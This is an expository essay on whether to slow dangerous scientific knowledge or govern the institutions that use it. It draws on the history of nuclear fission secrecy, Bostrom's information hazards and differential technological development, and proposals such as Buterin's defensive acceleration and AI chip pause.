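# Slowing Dangerous Knowledge or Governing the Institutions That Use It

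## The question and the terms it needs

Dangerous knowledge is scientific or technical understanding that makes it possible, cheaper or easier to build something that could kill very large numbers of people or end civilisation. Nuclear physics is the standard example, and people now argue about virology and artificial intelligence. People have long proposed two ways of dealing with such knowledge. Knowledge restraint means not seeking, funding or publishing certain knowledge, or delaying it. Institutional governance means changing the incentives and rules of the states, firms and laboratories that develop and deploy technologies, on the theory that competition leads them to turn published results into weapons or reckless products. Another school rejects both and holds that faster progress is safer.

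Nuclear fission is a useful first case because people tried to interrupt its development at several points between the laboratory and the bomb, and much of their correspondence survives.

### The path from fission to the bomb

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England, realised that if a neutron striking a nucleus released more than one new neutron, each of those could strike another nucleus, producing a growing chain reaction. He knew of no element that behaved this way, but he still feared the result. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought the chain reaction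 unworkable. They were right that it would not work by the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

The discovery followed in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons split uranium. Hahn published almost immediately, which left very little to conceal. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years, but three more physicists reached the idea independently within about a week of the news of fission.

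On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by now in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and promised to cable if American physicists agreed to hold back their papers. (Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!") No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a specific proposal. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, but Joliot did not. On 22 April *Nature* published his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure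 is about 2.5). Weart traces official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to that note.

The French refused partly because Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues also doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, expected to lose credit to whoever broke it, and needed that credit to raise money for nuclear power. These other reasons all came from competition between laboratories. This attempt at pure knowledge restraint failed in good part because there were no arrangements to make joining safe. Joliot came close to saying this himself in a letter to Szilard later that April, in which he accepted the principle of an agreement but wrote that it would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of taking up the question.

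Censorship came late, in 1940, when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. That made carbon suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists measured carbon incorrectly and committed themselves to deuterium, which they never got enough of. By the summer of 1940, a committee under Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was vetting American papers on fission, without government participation. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That degree of caution seems about right. On Ord's account, a bomb also required a far larger political commitment than any country except the United States made, so a correct figure for carbon would have removed only one of several German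 obstacles.

Anyone who had read the journals still had most of the work of building a bomb ahead of them. Engineers had to design a weapon around uranium-235 or plutonium, and somebody had to produce the material. Separating uranium-235 from the chemically identical uranium-238 took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, which at its peak employed a thousandth of the country's population. Uranium ore was a chokepoint, meaning something scarce that a technology needs and that somebody can therefore control. By the end of the war the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord, while a uranium shortage held back the Soviet programme until captured German uranium brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Low-grade ore is too common for such control to last. President Truman, not the physicists,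 had the authority to decide whether to use the bomb.

In the autumn of 1945, veterans of the project were already arguing that there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts. If they were right, only the later stages could still be controlled. Here are the stages, with the means each route has at each one.

| Stage | In the fission case | Knowledge restraint | Institutional governance |
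|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Hahn and Strassmann, December 1938 | Do not seek or fund the research | Change what states and firms pay for |
| Publication | The Paris papers, March and April 1939 | Withhold or delay papers | Change the rewards for being first |
| Engineering | Reactor and bomb design | Restrict access to designs and data | Agree with rivals not to develop |
| Production | Uranium separation, plutonium reactors | Restrict access to expertise | Control chokepoints, inspect plants |
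| Deployment | Bombs ready for the air force, 1945 | Almost none | License products, limit arsenals |
| Use | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | None | Rules of command, treaties, deterrence |

Institutional governance can have some influence on every row of the table, including discovery, because states and firms decide what research to fund. Restraint has almost no effect once a stockpile exists.

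### What counts as slowing knowledge

People use "slowing knowledge" for four policies that differ greatly in cost.

A general slowdown of science is the bluntest option. The biochemist Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, thought that a sufficiently universal protest could still stop research altogether, as public opinion in the Middle Ages had very nearly done. To prevent the atomic bomb this way, people would have had to halt much of the physics of the preceding decades. The philosopher Bostrom (2009), in *Information Hazards*, notes that basic work in quantum and particle physics, done without a weapon in mind, laid the foundations of the Manhattan Project. A slowdown on that scale would have held back medicine too.

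Relinquishment, which means abandoning one line of research, is much narrower. Bostrom gives a military argument for it that does not depend on goodwill. Suppose a country is well ahead of its rivals, but secrecy can protect a lead of only about one generation of weapons. Inventing new generations faster then does not lengthen the lead, because leaks help the rivals follow, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. A country already far superior in conventional arms might therefore lose by rushing to a fission bomb. The argument depends on confidence that nobody else is close, which the refugee physicists of 1939 did not have.

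Withholding publication means continuing the research but keeping the result secret, as Fermi did with his carbon measurement. Restricting access means letting only approved people have the result, the samples or the equipment. Weisskopf's telegram and Breit's committee combined the two. Neither policy prevents rediscovery, but both can delay it, and the delay is longer when the result is harder to find again. It was about a week for the chain reaction after fission, and years for the carbon measurement, which was difficult to make.

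### What counts as institutional reform

Critics who locate the danger in institutions may blame competition, capitalism or nationalism, sometimes all three together, but the remedies differ. Market competition is rivalry among firms for customers and investment. Safety rules that bind every firm equally soften it, and a monopoly ends it. Capitalism is a system of private ownership for profit, so it can continue under a monopoly. Rivalry between states can continue without either. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, after it had taken industry out of private hands, and the Manhattan Project was a government project that served no market.

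Haldane and Bertrand Russell argued over these targets a century ago. Speaking at Cambridge in February 1923, Haldane said research had little to fear from its enemies. He thought capitalism would protect scientists because their work was profitable, competing nations would not give up the advantages of research, and a Labour government would support it too. To the objection that man armed with science resembles "a baby with a box of matches", he replied that people would learn from the consequences, because applied science magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them. He argued that the Great War had made war absurd and pushed states into the League of Nations, and that another world war or two might persuade the majority to support a world state. He allowed a fair chance that such a war would instead put world organisation out of reach, in which case mankind would probably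 wait a couple of thousand years for another opportunity, a delay he considered negligible on a geological timescale.

Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, replied that science only helps those in power do what they already want, which was mostly to beat their rivals. He distinguished the targets more carefully than Haldane did. Competition, once between firms, had become mainly a struggle between nations for markets and raw materials. Private control of the sources of economic power meant that only the few who held it had liberty. But he did not think profit was the root of the trouble. He argued that two rival oil groups would grow richer by combining but stayed apart because their owners enjoyed the contest, much as two football teams could score more goals by cooperating but never do. His remedy was a world government, which he expected to come by force and to be cruel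 at first.

Neither man proposed to stop research, and both looked to some authority above nations. They disagreed about whether danger would produce that authority before people used the new powers on each other. The next world war did come, and it produced the United Nations. That is not the world state either had in mind, so the disagreement is still open.

### Dual use and information hazards

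Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Paris group wanted nuclear reactors for industrial power, but reactors also turn uranium into plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. DNA synthesis is a later example. Research with it can yield better treatments, but Bostrom worries about its spread because the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the 1918 influenza virus are public. Restraint therefore nearly always means giving up something worthwhile.

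Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The general idea of using fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard, and may be all that a capable developer needs. Pointing out the most dangerous of many published facts is an attention hazard because it saves an adversary the search, and clumsy censorship can have the same effect.

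Authors do not always recognise a hazard in their own work. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons would turn uranium-238 into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. Within weeks the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had carried out the first step of Turner's process. According to Weart, they had not seen the connection with fission.

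Bostrom's paper is a catalogue, and he does not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are. But his distinction between enemy hazards and development hazards bears directly on the choice between routes. An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens a particular adversary. A development hazard arises when progress in a field makes a severe accident likely or lends itself to abuse by many kinds of people, regardless of who is in conflict. Ending rivalry between states would reduce enemy hazards but do much less about development hazards, since a careless laboratory or a small violent group can cause a disaster even in a world at peace.

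### The difficulty of timing

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave his name to a dilemma about when to control a technology. Control is easy early on, when nobody knows the harms well enough to say what to control. By the time the harms are plain, people and firms have built their interests around the technology and resist. Haldane unintentionally illustrated the early stage in *Daedalus*, where he remarked that, on thermodynamical grounds, he did not much believe in the commercial possibility of induced radioactivity. Ten years after his talk, Szilard had the idea of the chain reaction. Szilard recognized the dilemma, writing in 1935 that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late to act.

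The dilemma is not absolute. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of success against pollution, where even new technologies did damage through familiar flows of energy and material. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before cleaning them up, and still roughly caught up. The article also classes risks from research among the easier to manage, which mildly supports acting early. But catching up counts as success only if the delay does no irreversible harm, and a technology that can end civilisation may not allow a second attempt.

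The pacing problem is the tendency of law and governance to lag behind the technologies they cover. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give several causes: developers know more than the officials who govern them, technology companies attract talent by paying more, and interest groups lobby to keep arrangements that benefit them. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, because a government that wants to keep pace must anticipate effects that are hard to foresee.

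Timing makes both restraint and institutional reform difficult. Restraint has to work early, so it must identify the dangerous line of research while most experts still think the danger is remote, as Fermi did in 1939. Much institutional reform comes later, when it faces established interests and has only slow instruments to use. Slow institutions can also delay restraint, because someone has to organise a pact to withhold results. In April 1940, more than a year after the news of fission, the American government's uranium committee was still almost inactive, and Szilard could get no answer at its meeting except that the scientists might censor themselves.

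### Three positions

People have raised the question about successive technologies. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive its own inventions. In 1978, after the first disputes over recombinant DNA, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer asked whether scientists should avoid some lines of inquiry, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for relinquishing parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In 2019 he proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, the hypothesis that some future discovery will probably devastate civilisation unless the world's institutions change a great deal.

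Advocates of knowledge restraint argue that the surest protection is not to acquire the knowledge that makes a catastrophe possible, or to acquire it much later. Advocates of institutional governance argue that somebody will acquire it anyway, so safety depends on ending or regulating the competition that turns it into weapons and reckless products. Advocates of faster progress argue that delay prolongs existing dangers, and that protections will arrive sooner if nobody holds research back.

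## Differential technological development

Differential technological development (DTD) is about when a dangerous technology arrives relative to the protections against it. Advocates of restraint and of institutional governance mostly argue about whether such a technology will arrive and who will control it. Bostrom coined the term DTD in a 2002 paper on the ways humanity might go extinct. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) reprints the passage that introduced the term and comments on it almost line by line.

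Bostrom argued that bans are too weak for some technologies. A ban that is sometimes violated may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. He also thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. He therefore proposed trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

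In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom restated the principle as slowing the development of dangerous technologies, where his 2002 definition had referred to their implementation. He also extended it to cover protection against natural hazards and disasters short of extinction. The change from implementation to development affects the choice between slowing dangerous knowledge and governing the institutions that use it. A government can slow implementation through institutional governance, such as licences, product rules and arms agreements, but slowing development usually requires somebody to leave research undone.

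### Why order matters even if people build everything

Steering technological development looks futile if somebody will eventually build every feasible technology. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a version of this claim. It holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives long-run examples, including Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage conceived in the 1820s and builders had mostly completed by 1991.

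Sandberg also gives a reason to expect the pattern, which he and Bostrom call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several laboratories can each take a step with global consequences, and each judges on its own whether the step is safe. Even if they all mean well, the step will be taken if just one of them misjudges it. If each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one will is 40% with ten laboratories and 92% with fifty.

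The conjecture is about which technologies are eventually developed, however, and leaves their timing open. A protective technology might arrive before the danger it protects against. If it doesn't, Bostrom wants the gap to be as short as possible, so that other countermeasures or luck can get people through it. Delaying a technology may also help if societies are becoming better able to handle it. He adds that even someone certain of devastation would probably prefer it to happen after they and the people they love are dead.

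Much of the order in which technologies arrived looks accidental. Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines, and he thinks the opposite order would have prevented the great epidemics of the New World. That seems optimistic, because the people bringing the vaccines would often have been the conquerors. He also points out that the unilateralist's curse has a helpful counterpart. Holding back a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone to abstain, whereas a single funder can start a protective project even if all the others mistakenly reject it.

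### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and a complete defence in year 18, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The chance of surviving a gap of *g* years is 0.99^*g*, so the total risk is 1 − 0.99^*g*.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Year 10 | Year 18 | 8 years | 7.7% |
| Delay the danger by three years | Year 13 | Year 18 | 5 years | 4.9% |
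| Bring the defence forward by three years | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Do both | Year 13 | Year 15 | 2 years | 2.0% |

Here, delaying the danger by a year reduces the risk exactly as much as developing the defence a year sooner, so a planner should choose whichever costs less. Slowing all of science to half speed, however, would raise the risk to 14.9%, because the danger would arrive in year 20 and the defence not until year 36.

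The example assumes that the two dates are independent, but often they are not. Nielsen notes that AI companies justify building more capable systems by saying they need them for safety research, and he accepts this claim for safety research as people usually define it. Where the defence depends on the dangerous technology in this way, delaying the danger by three years delays the defence too, and the gap stays at eight years.

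Slowing a dangerous technology can also bring forward the defence against it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how quickly to scale up a technology of unknown safety, describes an extension of its model in which the rate at which people find ways to make a harmful technology safe tends to fall as the technology spreads. On that assumption, slower scaling not only gives people time to learn how dangerous the technology is but also makes the harm easier to mitigate, so slowing is the better option.

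A much bigger assumption is that a complete defence ever arrives. If none does, the risk accumulated by year 100 is 59.5% without intervention and 58.3% with a three-year delay. The delay is worth having, but it only postpones the risk. Bostrom concedes that DTD does not by itself solve vulnerabilities that persist for a long time, either because protection is much harder to develop than destruction or because destruction keeps the advantage even when technology is mature. He thinks protective technology may be impossible for nuclear weapons.

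Biology may be another. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models how long a civilisation can survive once it has technologies able to end it, and lists reasons why the gap might never close. Each kind of attack may need its own defence. If living things are open to a million different attacks and each defence takes a year to develop, the exposure lasts a million years. Some defences may be impossible in principle, and even a working one is useless if the authorities decide too late to deploy it.

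If the defence in the table only halves the annual risk, doing both lowers the total risk over the century from 38.8% to 36.0%. Most of the benefit in the original table came from assuming that the defence ends the risk.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats differential technological development as a policy of delaying all risky technologies while investing in safety research, and doubts that countries could coordinate well enough to carry it out. If they could delay only advanced AI, an extra year might still reduce total risk, because the paper rates AI as probably the largest transition risk (a risk incurred once, when the technology arrives). But safety research has diminishing returns. At some point, the research done in another year of delay would remove less risk than that year added by giving somebody time to build a different dangerous technology, such as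 self-replicating nanotechnology. The paper therefore does not favour delaying AI for centuries.

### Risk-sensitive innovation

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg brought the principle into science policy with their preprint *Differential technology development* (2022). They published the peer-reviewed version in Science and Public Policy as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Work on responsible innovation had mostly dealt with one technology at a time. Sandbrink and his co-authors consider a whole portfolio, because some technologies reduce the risks of others. They present this approach as a way to generate options for governance, which officials should then weigh more broadly, and not as a replacement for such governance.

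In a summary of the preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues define four categories of technology. A risk-increasing technology does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. A safety technology modifies a risky technology to make it less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. A defensive technology, such as a sea wall, reduces the danger without changing the risky technology. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, and solar power is the usual example. The categories can be hard to separate. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, although they are part of the car.

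A safety technology also needs an organisation that wants to use it. Sandberg mentions permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The armed forces resented the locks and were slow to install them, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. In the terms of the worked example, the defence had arrived, but the risk had fallen less than one would expect from the date of invention.

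Differential technological development requires the foresight to identify technologies' effects in time and the power to speed up or delay their arrival. *Risk-sensitive innovation* finds that both are sometimes available.

Clean energy is its leading example. People could see the harm from burning fossil fuels, and persistent investment made substitutes available sooner. Sandberg describes this process for solar panels, whose price per module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total quantity shipped. After ten doublings, a module costs about 11% of its original price. Anyone who buys panels early, including a government that subsidises them, therefore helps cheap panels arrive sooner.

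This is good evidence that policy can change the timing of a technology, but weaker evidence about sudden catastrophes. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so even a late substitute prevents much harm, whereas a vaccine that arrives after an engineered pandemic does not.

People have a mixed record of foreseeing the effects of inventions and research. When somebody asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to block publication, and American engineers used his results in building a stealth bomber. This is another example of the Collingridge dilemma, and it occurred even though the censors were professionals looking for research with military uses.

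Still, some conditions make prediction easier. The risk may follow from a defining feature of the technology. For example, physicists knew long before any atomic bomb existed that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The technology may also improve along a smooth trend, like the falling cost of reading DNA, or spread slowly enough for people to observe its effects, as cars did.

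The power to change when a technology arrives varies just as much. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg calls them bad examples because each was part of an arms race and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Ordinary funding makes more difference in a field that few people have studied, or where engineers can improve an existing technical core. Sandberg also surveyed past bans and concludes that they slow a technology best when it needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. He found no ban that was completely effective, and bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap, desirable and easy to copy.

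Quantum-safe encryption meets nearly all the conditions that favour differential technological development. A fully developed quantum computer could break almost every encryption system now in use, and people have known this well in advance. Cryptographers are designing replacements that such a computer cannot break. The defence acts directly on the problem and builds on an existing technology, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others want it in place before the computer arrives. Few of the technologies that could kill millions meet so many of these conditions.

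### Disagreement over what protects

Nielsen's main objection is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies count as protective. He offers five examples and reports that people often insist a case is obvious while giving opposite answers.

- A second-strike force is a nuclear arsenal that can retaliate after an attack. It can devastate a country, and its purpose is to dissuade anyone from attacking.
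- A missile shield stops incoming weapons. Critics of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" plan argued that a country behind such a shield might be more willing to attack first, since it would have less to fear from retaliation.
- A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with advanced AI, or let companies and governments influence their thoughts.
- Vaccines protect, but an attacker who has immunised his own side can release a disease. Nielsen himself thinks vaccines clearly count as DTD overall.
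- Geoengineering might limit climate change. It might also disrupt the Indian monsoon, on which a large population depends for food.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) favours protective technologies but warns of a further problem with shields: a leading military power might strike early if it expected its rivals to acquire the same defences. In that case, the gap in the worked example would be most dangerous just before it closed.

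The geoengineering case is a weaker criticism of Bostrom than it looks, because he warned only against forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own. But his classifications do support Nielsen's general point. In 2002 he included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help defend against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call such work differential technological development, and wonders whether the label just depends on which danger people are worried about at the time. Yet he has come to think it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing protections. Bostrom also listed surveillance as risk-reducing, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

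Rather than abandon the idea, Nielsen asks for regular re-evaluation by independent and varied assessors, possibly using prediction markets, and for historical studies of technologies whose effects surprised people. Bostrom would deal with the difficulty by acting on the cases that seem fairly clear. He thinks nobody should work on biological weapons or on laser isotope separation, a method that could make uranium enrichment easier to hide, and that researchers should think twice before advancing DNA synthesis machines. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

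Sandberg's conditions help sort the rest of the list. Predictions are more reliable when a technology has mainly direct effects, and much less reliable when it serves many purposes or works through other people's reactions. A vaccine against a known virus has mostly direct effects. The value of a missile shield depends on how an adversary responds, and a brain-computer interface has too many uses for a single label. Funders can therefore act with some confidence on a smaller set of technologies, which excludes some of the most important ones, including advanced AI.

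Nielsen also objects that DTD assumes more technology will solve the problems technology causes, and so favours technical solutions and the people able to make them. Better forecasting would not remove this objection. Even a development that helps attack and defence equally, which Bostrom had called neutral, moves power towards technologists and away from everyone else. In this respect, Nielsen thinks, supporters of DTD resemble people who want almost unimpeded progress. Re-evaluation by varied assessors would help only if some of them were not technologists and had the authority to refuse a development.

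### Markets and the safety loop

Someone also has to want the safer technology. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well in some industries and badly in others, and attributes the difference to what he calls the safety loop. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, had three crashes in its first year and never really recovered. Passengers could see the danger and would not pay to fly on unsafe aircraft, so other manufacturers learned quickly from the Comet and made aircraft safer without needing a theory of differential technological development.

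The loop fails when the harm falls on third parties, spreads thinly over many people, comes decades later or is hard to measure. A firm can then profit from a technology whose risks exceed its benefits. Refrigerators show the loop both working and failing. Manufacturers replaced toxic ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safer for the people in the kitchen. The new chemicals damaged the ozone layer, but that harm gave customers no reason to complain to the shop.

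Nielsen proposes aligning a liberal society, including its markets, so that it strongly prioritises differential technological development (DTD) while preserving liberal values. One instrument would be a tax on risk, modelled on the pollution taxes economists recommend. He admits that most past solutions came by other means, often a mixture of government action and voluntary cooperation, and that harms which are hard to measure are hard to tax. He considered asking society to give DTD absolute priority but decided against it, because he suspected that a culture which puts safety before everything would damage itself in the long run. He leaves open how strong the priority should be and which liberal values should never be compromised.

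The proposal combines restraint with institutional governance. Part of its aim is for some technologies to come later or not at all, and it would use institutions to make dangerous work less rewarding than protective work. Nielsen also uses this idea to question Bostrom's claim that nobody can stop a technology with large commercial potential. He argues that commercial potential depends partly on public opinion and policy. Opponents of nuclear power did not secure a general ban, but they plausibly made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that nobody developed them. He takes no position on whether that was good for humanity.

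### Differential intellectual progress

The researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed differential intellectual progress, the principle of prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. Differential technological development is a special case of it. For AI, the broader principle requires scientific, philosophical and technical work on safety to stay ahead of work on capability. Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, adopted the term and tentatively suggested speeding up the social sciences. On this view, wisdom and better institutions are also things to accelerate.

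The difference from Bostrom is smaller than the names suggest. In 2002 he named peace and international cooperation as worthy goals outside technology, and in 2019 he defined technology to include institutional designs, organisational techniques and even ideologies. Sandbrink and colleagues considered "differential progress" as a title and saw merit in the wider scope, but kept to technology so that their work would fit the literature on responsible innovation. The choice still has practical consequences. A funder with a list of vaccines, sensors and filters may never consider paying for a better inspection agency, although the agency might close the same gap.

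### Defensive acceleration

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named the protective half of the principle d/acc. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes his explanation that the *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin wants technologies that make people harder to attack without making them depend on a powerful protector. Where attack is easy, he expects either continual danger or rule by whoever offers protection. (Economists and strategists have models of this balance between offence and defence, which belong with the case for faster progress.) He agrees with Nielsen that the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to the right technologies.

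In his original essay, Buterin was uneasy about slowing anything down. He argued that delay does harm and that in a world without a dictatorship, whoever cheats gets ahead. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) acknowledges that the essay had no specific strategy for slowing the dangerous technologies. The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said that half a century would be enough to build all these defences but that strong AI might be three years away.

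In reply he added two measures. The milder one would make users, and the firms that build or offer AI systems, legally liable for harm done with AI. Liability would perhaps also extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures each week from three international bodies. The signatures would authorize all the chips or none of them, so that no government could secretly exempt its own army.

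Buterin regards both as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years. In the worked example, his pause delays the danger from year 10 to year 11 or 12, so any further protection has to come from defensive technology.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) does not expect defences to make light regulation of AI safe, because they would have to work in every relevant domain and block all weapons of mass destruction. It accepts that developing defences faster could avert some of the risks, which is a fair reason to fund them, though not a good reason to rely on them alone.

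### Use by funders and governments

Private funders have taken up the half of differential technological development (DTD) that calls for accelerating protective technologies. Nielsen wrote in January 2024 that people were increasingly basing funding decisions on DTD, which was why its loose definition worried him. Later that year, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reported that Buterin's essay had inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive technology. In January 2025, Buterin mentioned progress on open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, and businesses that had received grants from Balvi, his philanthropic fund.

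He also describes the difficulty of choosing whom to fund. Protection is often a public good that benefits many people but is not profitable for anyone in particular. He had promoted a method that matches small donations with money from a central pool, and critics complained that it became a popularity contest that overlooked obscure but essential work. In his newer scheme, jurors compare two projects at a time, on the theory that people are better at such comparisons than at judging a project's value to humanity.

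Some governments have practised DTD without necessarily using the name. For example, DARPA, the American military research agency, funded ways to control and reverse gene editing through its Safe Genes programme. It is less clear how to make DTD a general policy. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still treated how governments could speed up defensive technology, other than by developing it themselves, as an open research question.

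Sandberg offers a political explanation for the emphasis on speeding up. Researchers resist threats to their funding and welcome new money, so a government can announce a vaccine programme far more easily than it can close a line of research. *Technology Speed Limits* nevertheless describes the idea of buying time as widespread in 2026 among the leading AI laboratories, whose own competition would have to slow for anyone to gain that time.

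When governments have slowed a technology, they have often done so to hold back a rival. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and from 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous and surprisingly hard to replicate, and he guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. If he is right, restricting ASML's sales gives governments real power over when a rival can make advanced chips. Buterin objects that such export controls rest on trusting one's own side and not the other. He would prefer limits that bind every country equally, though he accepts that these would be much harder to negotiate.

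## The case for slowing dangerous knowledge

Funders and governments have mostly taken up the cheaper half of differential technological development, which is paying for protection. The argument for slowing dangerous knowledge is older and does not depend on any protection arriving. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, and the essayist Phil Tanny each defend parts of it. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

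1. People cannot unlearn a discovery once it has spread.
2. Research keeps producing greater powers, some of them large enough to end civilisation.
3. People must manage each of these powers without a fatal error for as long as it exists.
4. Human judgement and institutions improve more slowly than the powers arrive.

If all four are true, the danger keeps growing, and the surest way to limit it is to acquire fewer such powers or acquire them later.

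Tanny states this view most plainly in *Our Relationship With Knowledge*, where he compares knowledge to food. For most of history people lived close to starvation, so it made sense to eat whatever they could get. Where food is now plentiful, more people die of diseases related to obesity than of starvation. He thinks science still has a "more is better" attitude left over from the centuries when knowledge was scarce. He wants people to weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits, which will sometimes mean refusing to learn something. He does not propose giving up knowledge altogether, just as nobody cures obesity by giving up food.

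### How far the premises hold

The claim that nobody can unlearn a discovery is the safest of the four. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. To show the danger, he imagines that Szilard had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this scenario, the American government bans nuclear physics outside secure facilities but cannot say why. Physicists who have lost their jobs speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. Somebody who opposes the ban publishes the secret, and scientists abroad discover it for themselves anyway. Even if the bombs destroy civilisation, the survivors pass the idea down until people can make sheet glass again.

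The case for slowing dangerous knowledge is strongest where very little separates reading about a weapon from having one. This isn't true of nuclear bombs, because the material for them is so hard to produce. But ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, and anyone can copy them. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000), Joy feared weapons that would require little more than knowledge. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics especially dangerous because their products might copy themselves, so a single release could spread without limit. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories.

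It is much less certain that research will keep producing powers on this scale. Tanny writes that abolishing nuclear weapons would only buy time, because the "assembly line" that made them would keep running. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely to come within twenty years. More than twenty-five years later, nobody has built one. Bostrom leaves open whether there is a civilisation-destroying discovery to be made, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there is none. That weaker claim is enough for the argument, because even a serious chance of ruin is a reason for care.

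On this argument, these powers must be managed without error because they are so great. People have always recovered from their mistakes with technology, and Tanny thinks they could do so only because their powers were limited. Civilisation survived even the Second World War because conventional explosives were too weak to destroy it. A scientific miscalculation could also be fatal, without any decision to attack. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the danger at three in a million, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Nine years later, American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom thinks we may be lucky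 that the second calculation was wrong and not the first.

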